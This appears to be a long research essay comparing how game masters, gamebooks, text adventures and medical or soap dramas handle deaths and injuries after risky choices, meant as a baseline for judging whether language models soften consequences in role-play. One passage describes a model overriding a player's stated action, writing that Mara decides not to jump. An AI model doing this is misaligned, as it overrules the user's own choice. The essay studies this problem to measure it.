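Many later games call these soft and hard moves. In Mara's case, "the roof tiles are sliding under your feet" would be soft, and "you're falling" would be hard. Vincent Baker, one of the designers of Apocalypse World, replied to D'Angelo that the game has no such division, only moves as hard as the game master wants. In The Daily Apocalypse's *Making Your Moves as Hard and Direct as You Like* (2018), D'Angelo found three meanings of "hard" in the rulebook. A hard move may be irrevocable, leave no chance to react, or be emotionally painful.

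A hard move can have a mild consequence. *Apocalypse World* (2011), one blogger's guide to hard moves, explains that the threatened consequence takes full effect immediately, whether large or small. If the threat was that Mara would drop the jewels, the hard move is that she drops them, which is only level 1 on the severity scale. So a model could carry out every threat it makes and still run a very gentle game if it never threatens anything serious.

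It's debatable how binding this is. Baker describes the passage on choosing moves as guidelines, but a participant in *so im finding that although i love pbta games i really hate* (2018), a discussion of games descended from this one, quotes the rulebook's instruction to treat the chapter on running the game as rules. On that reading, a game master who holds back a promised disaster for no reason in the story is breaking the rules.

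**The threefold model.** Players on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, worked out a more general account in the 1990s. It sorts a game master's decisions by what they are for. *Johns FAQ, Part 1* (Hetland, 1999) defines three styles:

- A *dramatist* game master decides according to what makes a satisfying story.
- A *gamist* game master tries to set the players a fair challenge, which they can solve if they play intelligently.
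- A *simulationist* game master decides only by what would really happen in the game world, and won't fudge to save a character or the plot.

In the document's example, the characters know that their target is in one of eight hotels. A dramatist may decide that the target is in the second hotel they search, to keep the story moving. A simulationist picks the hotel in advance and lets the players look, which takes four and a half searches on average if they search in random order. An observer couldn't tell from one transcript which kind of game master ran the game, because a simulationist's players will sometimes find the target in the second hotel too.

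In the earlier thread *Threefold model* (Henley, 1997), Mary Kuhner applied the three styles to a powerful enemy who could capture the player characters without a fight. In her account, a gamist gives them at least a slim chance to escape, because it's unfair for them to have no say. A simulationist has the enemy carry out the plan, even if the characters' position is hopeless. A dramatist allows the capture if something interesting can follow from it.

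Her dramatist isn't always the lenient one, though. In another case, the game master wants the characters captured, but they fight unexpectedly well. The dramatist secretly sends reinforcements, while the other two let them get away.

Kuhner avoided character death in her examples. She thought it would blur the distinctions, because many games are simulationist except that the heroes have "script immunity", meaning they can't die. This matters for measuring softening because a group may follow the logic of the world up to level 3 but not beyond it.

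Others in these discussions doubted the whole scheme. Brandon Blackmoor thought the three labels describe games about as well as "blue eyes", "red hair" and "hates Star Trek" describe people. Mark Grundy's objection in the 1997 thread matters more for predicting rulings. He argued that a game master can use any of the three aims to justify either leniency or harshness. If a mugger shoots a character at close range, a simulationist who dislikes the result can always justify a different one by citing bad light or the mugger's drug habit.

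Grundy thought recent events at the table were a better guide, because a game master who has just been hard on the players tends to go easier on them in the next scene. If he is right, rulings within a session aren't independent, and the same game master might cripple Mara one evening and spare her the next. A model's rulings may not show this pattern, so a comparison should treat the previous few scenes as part of the situation.

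### Agreements made before the game

Game masters never have to rule on some outcomes because the group has excluded them. Many groups do this with "lines and veils". A line is something that must not occur in the game, and a veil is something that can occur but stays out of view, as when a film cuts away before the torture begins. Groups may also use the X-card, a card marked with an X that any player can touch to remove something from the scene.

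The 2024 Dungeon Master's Guide on Roll20 has similar tools under other names. A hard limit covers a topic that nobody may mention or describe, and a soft limit covers one that needs care. Either kind can apply to a character's death. Players can write down their limits anonymously, and the game master compiles them into a non-negotiable list. During play, anyone can give an agreed signal, such as crossing their arms, without having to explain why. The group then fixes the scene and moves on.

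These tools affect a severity count in different ways. A veil hides the details of an outcome that did occur, so a scorer may still work out that a prisoner lost a hand. An X-card undoes something already under way, and if a player invokes it with a silent gesture, an audio transcript shows only a sudden change of direction. A line usually leaves no trace, because the group agreed on it before recording began and the game master avoids the subject throughout, so a session with a line against death has no deaths in it.

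Agreements that exclude character death can distort a comparison between game masters and a model. Suppose forty game masters rule on Mara's jump, and ten of them run games for groups with such an agreement. The other thirty kill her 20% of the time, so there are six deaths in forty rulings, or 15%. A model that has not been told of any agreement and kills her 15% of the time matches the overall human rate, but it is 5 percentage points more lenient than the game masters who were free to kill her. Any death it ruled at the other ten tables would also break their agreement.

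## Gamebooks and text adventures

Game masters improvise, so learning how they rule requires watching them or asking them. Interactive fiction is easier to study because its authors wrote the consequences in advance. In a gamebook, the reader makes a choice and turns to the page given for it. In a text adventure, the player types commands such as "go north" and a computer program prints what happens. A patient reader or player can find and count nearly all the ways the hero can die.

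Arnaudo (2023), in *Studying Gamebooks*, defines a gamebook as a printed story divided into sections, with links that take readers along different paths to different endings. The smallest gamebook has three sections, a beginning and two endings. The best-known series, *Choose Your Own Adventure*, consists of simple branching stories for children. *Fighting Fantasy*, which first appeared in the 1980s, adds dice, combat and equipment for older readers.

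### Five kinds of ending

Christian Swinehart, an interaction designer, analysed twelve gamebooks page by page and colour-coded their endings in five categories, which the data visualisation site FlowingData lists as great, favorable, mediocre, disappointing and catastrophic. Only the catastrophic endings are likely to match a severe outcome. A disappointing ending may only mean going home without the treasure, which is level 0 or 1 on the severity scale.

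Swinehart then arranged the books by date. According to The Marginalian's *Nonsequential Narratives* (2009), the number of endings gradually fell, and books with a single favourable ending replaced those with a mixture of middling ones.

A fall in the number of good endings doesn't necessarily mean that gamebooks became harsher, because a smaller number can still be a larger share. Four out of 40 is 10%, while one out of five is 20%. The trend may also reflect which books Swinehart chose. The Electronic Literature Directory names several series in connection with his work, including one based on Dungeons & Dragons and one based on the text adventure *Zork*. According to the games magazine Kill Screen, early Choose Your Own Adventure books rarely had one ending that was clearly the best, and building towards a single ideal ending was more typical of other series, such as the Zork books. Swinehart's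 set has only twelve books, so a few late ones from such series could produce much of the change.

### Endings, paths and readers

Even a perfect count of catastrophic endings wouldn't tell us how often readers reach one. Take a tiny invented gamebook about Mara, the thief from the severity scale, who is on a roof with the city watch behind her:

- **Page 1.** She can jump to the next roof (page 2) or run down the stairs (page 3).
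- **Page 2.** She falls and dies.
- **Page 3.** She can leave through the kitchen (page 4) or the cellar (page 5). Both of those pages lead to the courtyard (page 6).
- **Page 6.** She can slip out of the gate (page 7) or hide in a hay cart (page 8).
- **Pages 7 and 8.** She gets away.

The book has five paths and three endings, one of which is bad. The jump is one path, and the stairs lead to the other four (two ways out of the house times two ways out of the courtyard). A reader who tosses a coin at each choice jumps half the time.

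| What we count | Bad share |
|---|---|
| Paths through the book | 1 in 5, or 20% |
| Endings | 1 in 3, or 33% |
| Readings by someone who chooses at random | 1 in 2, or 50% |

Counting real readers' choices would give another figure. If only one in ten jumps, 10% of readings end in death. If the jump is the only risky choice in the book, the death rate per risky choice is 100%, because everyone who jumps dies. The figures differ even though the author is equally harsh in all of these calculations.

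The rate of bad outcomes per risky choice is the useful one for judging whether a model softens consequences. But a gamebook's author rules on each choice only once, and the ruling applies to every reader. The probability that Mara dies if she jumps is therefore either 0 or 1, whereas if many game masters ruled on the same jump, she might die in 30% of the rulings. Each choice in a gamebook gives about as much evidence as one ruling by one game master, so a useful reference rate would need risky choices from many books by many authors.

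### A random reader in thirteen books

Stephen Boyles has begun to analyse all 184 books in the original series. His web page, *Choose Your Own Adventure*, covers the first thirteen. He scores each ending from 1 to 5, where 5 is the best possible, 4 slightly positive, 3 neutral, 2 slightly negative and 1 very negative, which often means that the hero dies. Occasionally he gives a 0, for instance when the hero's death also causes many others. He then works out the average score of a reader who makes every choice at random, and defines

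**difficulty = 5 − expected score of a random reader**

If the death in Mara's book scores 1 and both escapes score 5, a reader who chooses at random can expect a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, so the book's difficulty is 2. This measure accounts for how easy each ending is to reach, which a plain count of endings ignores.

Here are five of the thirteen books, including the easiest and the hardest:

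| Book | Endings | Paths | Difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deadwood City* | 37 | 156 | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| *Who Killed Harlowe Thrombey?* | 14 | 47,358 | 1.38 | 3.62 |
| *The Cave of Time* | 40 | 54 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| *Inside UFO 54-40* | 30 | 57 | 2.58 | 2.42 |
| *Journey Under the Sea* | 43 | 202 | 3.29 | 1.71 |

The mean difficulty of all thirteen is about 2.43, so the average random reading scores 2.57, between slightly negative and neutral.

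That average limits what the death rate could be, but it doesn't give the rate itself. Leaving aside the occasional 0, if every random reading of Journey Under the Sea scored either 1 or 5, 82% would have to score 1 to give an average of 1.71. If the better readings all scored 2 instead, the figure would be 29%. The true share of very negative readings is somewhere between the two. By the same reasoning, the share is at most 30% in Deadwood City and averages at most 61% across the thirteen books. These ranges are wide, but they suggest that a random reader comes to a terrible end more often in Journey Under the Sea than in Deadwood City.

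Difficulty also varies between authors in the same series. The seven books by Edward Packard have a mean difficulty of 2.16, and the five by R. A. Montgomery have a mean of 2.68. Packard's books range from 1.18 to 2.96, a much wider spread than the gap between the two means. A model could therefore be softer than one Packard book and harsher than another.

Pooling all the paths through the thirteen books in Boyles's table would be a bad way to judge how harsh they are, because the result would mostly reflect one book. The mystery *Who Killed Harlowe Thrombey?* has 97% of the paths but only 3% of the endings. Readers can interview its suspects in different orders, and one page offers twelve choices, so the number of paths multiplies quickly.

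The scores are one person's judgement, and Boyles found some endings of *The Third Planet from Altair* hard to rate. Some terrible endings involve no death. In *The Mystery of Chimney Rock*, for example, a curse can force the reader to piece together a broken china cat forever, which is arguably as final as dying. The first thirteen books also may not be representative of the other 171, especially if the series changed over time as Swinehart's work suggests.

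### What the printed endings leave out

The simplest gamebooks print every death, but those with dice do not. Arnaudo explains that when a hero dies in a dice fight, this tragic ending appears nowhere in the text. In the second book of the *Lone Wolf* series, readers fight between one and three battles before they reach a certain section. If each battle had a 20% chance of killing the hero (an invented figure), the hero would die 20% of the time on a route with one battle and 49% of the time on a route with three. A count of printed endings would miss all of these deaths, so including them would require simulating the fights.

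A gamebook can also hide a defeat in a loop. In *Creature of Havoc*, a hero who reaches section 39 has to fight one Chaos Warrior after another until the links lead back to section 39. The loop has no exit, so the reader has lost without reaching an ending.

*Inside UFO 54-40* has the opposite problem. Its best ending, on the paradise planet Ultima, adds to the count of good endings, but no choice leads there. Readers can find it only by ignoring the instructions.

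Another difficulty is that readers choose what the hero attempts, but not what happens. In *Lair of the Lich*, turning to page 111 leads to an ambush and death. If the passage the hero took looked no more dangerous than the others, the death was bad luck rather than the result of a risky choice. Arnaudo thinks occasional surprises like this make a story more exciting and realistic, though a book that constantly defeats expectations becomes frustrating. A model that let the hero pass unharmed would be softer than the book, but probably few players would complain.

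The format probably encourages death too. An author who has to fit around 40 endings into a short book needs ways to stop the story quickly, and killing the hero always works. A game master who wants to keep playing next week has a reason to keep the characters alive. Heroes probably also die more often in horror gamebooks than in romance ones.

### The cruelty scale

Text adventures raise the question of what a player loses by dying. In 1996, the game designer Andrew Plotkin described his new game *So Far* as "cruel", and another member of a Usenet group took this to mean difficult. Plotkin (1996) replied with a five-point scale based on whether players can get stuck, meaning they can no longer win, and whether they can tell.

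IFWiki's *Cruelty scale*, a page in a volunteer encyclopedia of interactive fiction, illustrates the mildest rating, Merciful, with a player who walks past a key, crosses a bridge and finds a locked door. The player can always go back for the key. The other four bridge examples in this table are invented. The last column gives the number of works under each rating in IFWiki's *Category:Works by cruelty scale*.

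| Rating | Meaning | The bridge | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merciful | You can't get stuck | You can cross back and fetch the key | 594 |
| Polite | You can get stuck or die, but you know at once | The bridge breaks under you and you die | 410 |
| Tough | You can see beforehand that a step is irrevocable | A sign warns that the bridge will hold only one crossing | 106 |
| Nasty | You find out just after taking the step | The bridge collapses behind you without warning | 64 |
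| Cruel | You may not find out even then | A thief quietly takes the key once you have crossed | 128 |

The only fatal version of the bridge is rated Polite, the second mildest rating. In the Cruel version nobody gets hurt, but the player may wander for hours before realising that the game became unwinnable long ago. Cruelty in this sense differs from severity, which is about what happens to the character.

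About 46% of the 1,302 ratings on IFWiki are Merciful, but we can't work out a death rate from the ratings because volunteers choose which games to rate, and a Merciful game may still contain deaths. In *The Zarfian Cruelty Scale, Revisited* (2019), Plotkin argues that games set in a time loop, where the hero may die repeatedly but always gets another try, mostly keep to the spirit of the Merciful rating.

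Plotkin also admitted that his scale isn't fully objective, because people disagree about what is obvious. Some players would save the game before entering a black temple full of evil chanting, while others would be shocked to die inside. People labelling risky choices will disagree in the same way, so several should label each choice independently.

### The case against sudden death

Many early text adventures killed players without warning. In *A Bill of Player's Rights*, Nelson (1993) made freedom from this the player's first right, giving the example of a room with three exits, two of which lead to instant death. He also argued that players should be able to win without knowledge from "past lives". If a bomb is buried under an ordinary floor, for example, a player should not have to be blown up to learn where to dig. In *The Craft of Adventure*, a later version of the list, he added that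 an irrevocable act is fair only if the game warns the player that it can't be undone.

Nelson accepted small elements of chance but warned that they add up. In an early edition of the game *Adventureland*, bees in a bottle have an 8% chance of suffocating each turn, and the player has to carry them for 10 or 11 turns, so they survive the trip only about 40% of the time.

Ron Gilbert, a designer at Lucasfilm Games, had made a similar case in a 1989 essay called "Why Adventure Games Suck". *Monkey Island* (2017), a history of his best-known game, quotes the essay at length. Gilbert wanted careful and observant players to be able to finish a game without dying or saving. He still wanted some deadly situations, because he considered danger part of drama.

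Ron Gilbert's next game, *The Secret of Monkey Island* (1990), went further by making death almost impossible. *Better luck next time*, an article on death in adventure games, points out that the hero can hold his breath for only ten minutes, so a player who leaves him underwater for longer will kill him. The article *Monkey Island* therefore exaggerates slightly when it describes death in the game as impossible. The game also mocks its more lethal rivals with a fake death scene in which the hero falls off a cliff. Gilbert's view later hardened, and Softpedia's *Ron Gilbert Does Not Believe in Adventure Game Death* quotes him as saying that death has no place in the genre.

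Other designers disagreed. Lori Ann Cole, who co-designed the *Quest for Glory* games, opposed capricious death but thought that players needed the possibility of dying to feel that anything was at stake. This is close to the complaint about lenient models. Her position is compatible with Nelson's, because he objected only to unfair deaths, and a game can warn players fairly and still kill those who ignore the warning. His list therefore doesn't support a model that never kills anyone, although Gilbert's later view could.

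In a reply to Nelson, Gareth Rees proposed a different way to spare players. If a player at the edge of a chasm types "north", the game could reply that the hero decides not to jump, instead of killing the hero. Rees thought this would hold players' attention longer than reloading the game. Neil Guy found it presumptuous, since he might want to jump and could always take the move back.

Language models can do the same thing. If a player says that Mara jumps and the model writes that she decides not to, she comes to no harm, but the model has replaced the player's action instead of deciding its outcome. Scorers should record such cases separately, because otherwise a model that overrules players would look the same as one that lets every jump succeed.

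### Why undo makes death cheap

Guy could be relaxed about the chasm because many text adventures have an "undo" command that takes back the last move. Another participant, Stephen Granade, argued that dying is no handicap in a game with undo. Players can also save the game and restore it later, although this takes some foresight.

How much a player loses by dying therefore depends partly on the equipment. In *The Zarfian Cruelty Scale, Revisited*, Plotkin recalls saving games on Apple II floppy disks, which cost a dollar or more each and held between three and eight saves. Undo later made it much easier to recover from a mistake, but until 2004, games written with the popular authoring system Inform 6 could take back only one turn. When *Counterfeit Monkey* came out, it was so complex that one program for playing such games had no room to store even a single move, which left some players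 without undo. A fatal mistake would have set them back much further than other players, although the game's text was the same for everyone.

PopMatters' *Sierra vs. Lucasarts* quotes Gilbert's argument that restoring a saved game also breaks the player's belief in the story. This effect is harder to measure, but if Gilbert is right, a death that takes only ten seconds to undo may still spoil the mood, which gives designers a reason to avoid it.

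### Severity depends on what can be reversed

A death can be reversed inside the story or outside it. Zork sometimes brings a dead hero back to life and deducts points. That death still happened in the story, and it counts as level 2, like other deaths that don't last. An undo command removes the death from the story, so if the hero dies in a fall, the player can undo the move and take the stairs as though the fall had never happened.

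When comparing storytellers, it makes sense to score the first ruling, before any undo, because that is the storyteller's answer to the player's action. How far back the player can go should be a separate entry, because players will experience a death they can undo with one command very differently from a death that ends a two-year campaign, even though both may be level 4 as the storyteller describes them.

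This matters when collecting data from chatbots, because many let users edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply. Suppose 100 players have Mara jump and the model kills her 30 times. If 24 of those 30 players go back and take the stairs instead, the saved conversations contain 76 jumps and 6 deaths. The death rate appears to be 8%, when it was 30%. A researcher who has only the final conversations would accuse the model of softening consequences, although the players removed most of the deaths by going back.

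Authors are probably also more willing to kill a character when the player can easily undo the death. A gamebook reader can keep a finger on the previous page, and the author of a text adventure knows that the player can type "undo". Tabletop groups usually can't go back so easily. Death rates from interactive fiction are therefore a better comparison for short chatbot games that allow retries than for a long campaign whose players have agreed to accept the results.

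### Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI

Researchers have already labelled some text games in detail, though for a different purpose. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Over six months, a group of students learned the games' programming language, read the source code and marked every line they considered morally significant. Working from the code let them cover situations that few players would find.

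Each label records whether something is good or bad, whether it concerns the agent or its environment, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. The labels come from the code rather than from a complete playthrough, so they can miss context. As a partial check, *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) showed excerpts from the games to crowdworkers and collected five judgements on each. The workers considered 81% of the labelled situations morally significant in context.

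This figure doesn't measure how often the original labellers agreed with each other. It also can't show how many important situations they missed, because it covers only situations they labelled. The researchers concluded that the more detailed labels were noisier guides to what is acceptable in context. More detailed severity labels may well be noisier too. Labellers will probably find it easier to agree that Mara got hurt than to agree on whether her injury was level 2 or 3.

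The bigger obstacle is that the labels mainly describe what the player does to others. In the opening example of *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, an agent finds someone in need and can help, fail to help, steal from the victim or destroy evidence. To study softening, we would also need to know whether anyone catches the thief and what happens next. Labels that concern the agent may include some harm to the player character, so they would be a reasonable place to start.

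That example also shows why human-written games may be a lenient standard for bad behaviour. All four courses of action earn zero points, so the game's score doesn't punish the theft. A thief might still face consequences in the story, but a model that lets the thief go free isn't necessarily softer than the games' writers.

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, applies a similar idea to games in which players pick from a list of choices. Its labels also mainly concern the player character's conduct, such as deceiving people, hurting them or gaining power over them. Neither collection can therefore be used as it is to show what happens to the player character. A researcher could still go through the games again, pick out the risky choices and record the worst thing that happens to the player character after each one.

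## Film and television compared with real outcomes

A gamebook's death rate can't be checked against a real one, because nobody knows how often people would die jumping between rooftops in an invented city. Medical dramas are easier to check because hospitals keep records. Since the 1990s, doctors and epidemiologists have counted what happens to characters on screen, often because they worry that viewers believe what they see, and several have compared their counts with real rates. These comparisons help show whether human storytellers are accurate and, if not, whether they are too harsh or too gentle.

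### Violence without an aftermath

The National Television Violence Study was a three-year survey of violence on American television in the 1990s. According to *National Television Violence Study Volume 1*, researchers randomly selected 2,693 programmes, about 2,500 hours, from 23 channels over 20 weeks. They recorded the context of violence as well as its amount. Portrayals differ in whether they show the victim's pain, according to the encyclopedia article *National Television Violence Study*.

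The project's findings use three different denominators:

- Of violent interactions, 58% showed no pain, 47% showed no harm and 40% showed harm unrealistically.
- Of violent scenes, 86% had no blood or gore.
- Of violent programmes, 16% showed realistic long-term consequences.

The 16% figure could make television look more realistic than it is. A programme with twenty fights counts even if only one of them causes a lasting injury, so the share of fights with realistic consequences may be far lower.

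Most of the violence also went unpunished, according to Education Week's *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (1998). This is consistent with villains often losing in the end. If a villain attacks ten people and falls off a cliff after the tenth attack, a count by scene could show nine of the ten attacks unpunished, while a count by villain would show every villain punished. Someone scoring a role-playing game must also choose whether to count by scene or by character, because a hero who insults the king and gets only a stern look may still be arrested three scenes later.

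These figures describe what appears on screen, so they are only a rough guide to how mild the outcomes were. The camera may cut away before the victim feels anything, and some attacks probably miss. The project also had no data on real fights for comparison. Its figures are good evidence that television leaves out the aftermath of violence, but they can't show whether characters die too rarely.

### Resuscitation in medical dramas

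A better test is what happens when a character's heart stops. Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television*, watched 97 episodes of *ER*, *Chicago Hope* and *Rescue 911*. They counted a case whenever someone performed chest compressions, said that a patient was having "an arrest", or shocked an unconscious patient to treat a dangerous heart rhythm. Two doctors independently coded the first ten episodes and agreed completely on who received resuscitation and who survived, so one of them coded the rest alone.

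Of the 60 patients, 46 (77%) survived the immediate emergency, while the highest survival rate in the medical literature was 40%. Diem and colleagues estimated that 67% lived to leave hospital, compared with at most 30% in reality.

The 67% figure assumes that 18 patients whose fate *ER* never revealed all left hospital alive. Only 22 patients (37%) clearly did. The figure also includes *Rescue 911*, which re-enacts real rescues chosen because they succeeded, and all 18 of its patients lived. In the two fictional dramas, between 4 and 22 of the 42 patients (10% to 52%) left hospital alive, depending on how many of the patients with unknown fates survived.

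The patients also differed from real ones. On television, 65% were children, teenagers or young adults, and only 28% of the arrests had a cardiac cause, compared with 75% to 95% in reality. Diem and colleagues acknowledged that these differences made the comparison problematic.

Only one survivor had an obvious lasting disability. He was a real patient on *Rescue 911*, a boy whose speech remained slurred. The two fictional dramas showed no disabled survivors.

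*Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* (Bitter, Patel and Hinyard, 2021) reduced the case-mix problem by separating injuries from medical causes. It covered 123 episodes of three newer dramas, with 106 resuscitations. After an injury, 29% of television patients survived in good condition and 2% survived with severe disability, compared with 3.2% and 4% of real patients. About one in sixteen of these television survivors was severely disabled, against more than half of the real ones. When the cause was medical, 32% of television patients survived in good condition, compared with 6.9% of real patients.

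Bitter and colleagues' coding rule probably exaggerates the contrast. They put anyone who was awake and talking after resuscitation in the good group, which also includes people with moderate disabilities. A permanent moderate disability is level 3 on the severity scale, so some lasting harm may be counted as a good outcome. They also couldn't tell what happened to about a fifth of the television patients.

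Other dramas are harsher. Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in "The Pitt"*, studied a hospital drama known for its realism and compiled earlier counts alongside figures from real registries:

| Source of patients | Resuscitations | Heartbeat restored | Known to have left hospital alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ER*, *Chicago Hope*, *Rescue 911* | 60 | 77% | 37% |
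| *Grey's Anatomy*, *House M.D.* | 46 | 70% | 50% |
| *ER*, in a later count | 136 | 38% | 5% |
| *Star Trek* | 96 | 12% | Not available |
| *The Pitt* | 16 | 56% | 46% of the 13 with a known outcome |
| Europe, outside hospital | 25,171 | 33% | 8% |
| United States, in hospital | 235,560 | About 70% | 22% |

The 5% for *ER* may be too low, since the series rarely follows patients after they leave the emergency department. The figure for *The Pitt* comes from only 13 patients, so the underlying rate could be from about 19% to 75%, which includes the real rate for hospital patients.

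Doctors in *Star Trek* restored a heartbeat less often than real doctors do, but 10 of the 11 patients they revived had a good neurological outcome. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* reports the same outcome for 25 of 26 survivors. Survival rates vary widely between dramas, but lasting brain damage is rare wherever researchers could check for it.

### More deaths and fewer lasting injuries

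*Grey's Anatomy effect* (Serrone, Weinberg and colleagues, 2018) compared 290 injured patients from 269 episodes of *Grey's Anatomy* with 4,812 real patients from a national database. The television patients died more often (22% against 7%), but a smaller share of the survivors went on to long-term care (6% against 22%).

The second pair of percentages covers only survivors, so it helps to convert everything to a rate per 100 patients:

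| Per 100 injured patients | *Grey's Anatomy* | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 22 | 7 |
| Survived and went to long-term care | 5 | 20 |
| Survived without going to long-term care | 73 | 73 |

If we treat long-term care as a rough sign of lasting harm, 27 of every 100 patients had a severe outcome in both columns. But *Grey's Anatomy* has three times as many deaths as the real data and about a quarter as many lasting injuries. The match in the totals is probably a coincidence, and long-term care is an imperfect measure, since some patients recover there and others live with a disability at home. Even so, the example is a good reason to report levels 3 and 4 separately, because a combined count would make *Grey's Anatomy* look accurate.

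The television patients may have been more badly hurt than the real ones, since 71% went straight to the operating room, compared with 25% of real patients. Worse injuries could explain the extra deaths on television, but they should also leave more survivors in long-term care, unless nearly all the worst cases died. Serrone and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only severely injured survivors. Half of those on television left the hospital within a week, compared with 20% in reality, so the quick recoveries are hard to explain by milder injuries.

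### Soap operas

Soap operas follow the same characters for years, so researchers can estimate a death rate per year of life. *Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television* (Crayford, Hooper and Evans, 1997) calculates standardised mortality ratios for characters in *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* from 1985 to mid-1997. The ratio is the actual number of deaths as a percentage of the number expected among real people of the same ages over the same years, so 100 means an ordinary risk.

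Crayford and colleagues calculated death rates for soap opera characters on a scale where 100 is the ordinary risk. *Coronation Street* scored 353 and *EastEnders* 771. *EastEnders* had 17 deaths when about two would have been normal. Because there were so few deaths, the 95% range for *EastEnders* is wide, from 415 to 1,127, but even the bottom of it is about four times the ordinary risk.

Across four British soaps, 64% of deaths came from external causes such as accidents, murders and suicides, 2.7 times the share expected at those ages. Two of the four, *Brookside* and *Emmerdale*, had even more deaths than *EastEnders*. Crayford and colleagues suspected that these two were the most dangerous, but they had no full list of characters for either, so they could not calculate death rates to confirm it.

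Soap opera characters usually recover from comas. *Epidemiology and prognosis of coma in daytime television dramas* (Casarett, Fishman and colleagues, 2005) used online plot summaries to find 64 characters in nine American soaps who were unconscious for at least a day. Of these, 57 (89%) recovered fully, five died and two remained in a vegetative state. Among those whose coma was not caused by an injury, 21 of 23 characters returned to normal, compared with 1 of 169 real patients.

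Plot summaries may leave out subtle disabilities, and the soaps had few elderly patients, who tend to do worse. Neither seems large enough to explain the gap. Casarett and colleagues even overcounted deaths, because two of the five dead characters later turned out to be alive.

Soap characters can have a high overall death rate even if few of their comas are fatal. Suppose one in 100 real people falls into a coma and half of those patients die, which gives 0.5 deaths per 100 people. If 20 in 100 soap characters fall into a coma and only 8% of them die, the soap has 1.6 deaths per 100 characters. The soap has more deaths because comas are far more common there, even though each one is much less likely to be fatal. Heroes in an adventure game probably also face danger far more often than real people do, so a high number of deaths per character doesn't show that any single danger is especially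 lethal.

*Death is certain, the time is not*, a study of *Game of Thrones*, measured how many hours of running time characters survived after first appearing. Neither a rate per screen hour nor a rate per risky choice is comparable with Crayford's rate per year.

The long-running radio serial *The Archers* is a partial exception. *A series of unfortunate events?* (Stepney, 2011) counted 15 deaths among its 115 characters over 20 years. The rate for men was 7.8 deaths per 1,000 a year, slightly below the national figure of 8.5, and the rate for women was also close to normal. Accidents and suicide were still overrepresented, although this finding rests on only four deaths. The serial also shows that long-running fiction can portray lasting harm. One character's Alzheimer's disease developed over six years, and another still had mental health problems six years after a man's suicide.

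### Children's films

In *CARTOONS KILL*, Colman, Kingsbury and colleagues (2014) tested whether children's fiction softens outcomes by timing the first on-screen death of an important character in 45 of the highest-earning animated films and 90 popular dramas for adults. An important character was a main character, a friend or relative of one, or the main villain.

Two thirds of the animated films had such a death, compared with half of the dramas. After adjusting for the films' length and age, the risk of a first death at any given moment was 2.5 times as high in the animated films (95% range 1.3 to 4.9). The risk of a murder was 2.8 times as high, but this estimate is less certain (range 1.02 to 7.58).

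Colman and colleagues compared children's films only with other films, so their results don't show that death is more common in children's films than in real life. They also left out dramas tagged as action or adventure, which probably made the films for adults look safer. They stopped counting at the first death in each film, so the films for adults may have had more deaths in total.

Who dies is more relevant to role-playing. The first victim was more often a parent, a child or the villain in the animated films, and more often the protagonist in the adult dramas. A count limited to heroes would miss much of the harm in children's films. Losing a loved one is also a severe outcome, so a scorer should record what happens to a player character's family and friends. Most of these losses are permanent. *Loss of a Parent in Disney and Pixar Films* identifies only one film, *Raya and the Last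 Dragon*, in which a parent's death is reversible.

### Why writers depart from real rates

According to Medical Xpress (2018), most plotlines in *Grey's Anatomy* have to finish within an hour-long episode. Death or full recovery can end a story that quickly, but rehabilitation takes months. This may be the simplest explanation for why the show has both too many deaths and too few lasting injuries.

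Lantos, a researcher on the 1996 resuscitation study, wrote in The University of Chicago Magazine that scriptwriters tease viewers with possible failure before giving them a happy ending. Crayford and colleagues made the opposite point about soaps, that they have to be melodramatic to be interesting. A writer can do both by putting characters in terrible danger and then rescuing most of them.

Plots also need deaths for other purposes. Colman and colleagues note that absent parents give young heroes adversity to overcome and leave them free to have adventures. An attack gives the hero an enemy, which an illness usually doesn't. In *This is the End*, a study of death in popular films, most of the main death-related events were attacks, while accidents and deaths from illness were rare.

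A returning character's survival may depend on the actor. Stepney suggests that *The Archers* has so many fatal heart attacks partly because the writers sometimes have to remove a character whose actor has died suddenly. Such deaths are unrelated to how dangerous the character's life was, and a game master rarely faces the same problem.

Ratings rules and poetic justice are harder to assess. A G rating in the United States means a film contains nothing likely to offend children of any age, yet Colman and colleagues found many deaths in a sample of films rated G or PG (parental guidance). The rules may limit gore more than death, but Colman and colleagues did not measure gore. They mention that children's films often present a villain's death as justified. If so, part of the death rate reflects what writers think villains deserve, and it would be a poor guide to how often heroes should die.

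### What carries over to role-playing

The most useful lesson is that fiction can skew the mix of outcomes toward death and full recovery. When Mara falls between two rooftops, a writer with the habits of *Grey's Anatomy* would tend to kill her or have her back on her feet the next week, and would rarely leave her unable to run again. A model that copied this pattern could match human fiction while producing very few outcomes at level 3. Whether it should copy the pattern is a separate question, but researchers can check for it by comparing how often the model and the humans produce each level.

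The rates themselves transfer poorly to role-play, because a viewer makes no choices and the softening gap is about what follows from a player's choice. Diem and colleagues estimated the probability that a character would die once their heart had stopped. That covers only the last of the five steps to a character's death, whether anyone saves or revives the victim. It can't be used to judge how often a reckless act should stop someone's heart.

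Some of the deaths don't follow from a decision. In *Finding Nemo*, a barracuda eats Nemo's mother about four minutes into the film. Her death sets up the story, much as a game master might begin a campaign with the murder of a hero's parents. Neither event shows how the storyteller would decide the outcome of a risky choice.

Researchers could mark every risky choice a character makes in the same films and episodes and record what follows. That would show how often each outcome occurs per risky choice, but the rate still wouldn't be neutral, because a screenwriter decides both what the hero attempts and whether it works. The screenwriter may include a desperate leap because the plot depends on its success. In most games, the player, not the game master, decides that Mara jumps, and the player doesn't know how the jump will end.

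## How genre changes the reference rate

Genre affects how often characters die, since a hospital drama needs patients in danger and a romance mostly doesn't. It also affects what counts as a disaster. Gamebooks show both effects.

Jeremy Douglass's Transverse Reading Project maps the branching plots of hundreds of interactive stories, mostly from a gamebook collection at the University of California, Santa Barbara. A student on the project chose three or four books from each of four genres, each from a different series, and noted what happened in every ending.

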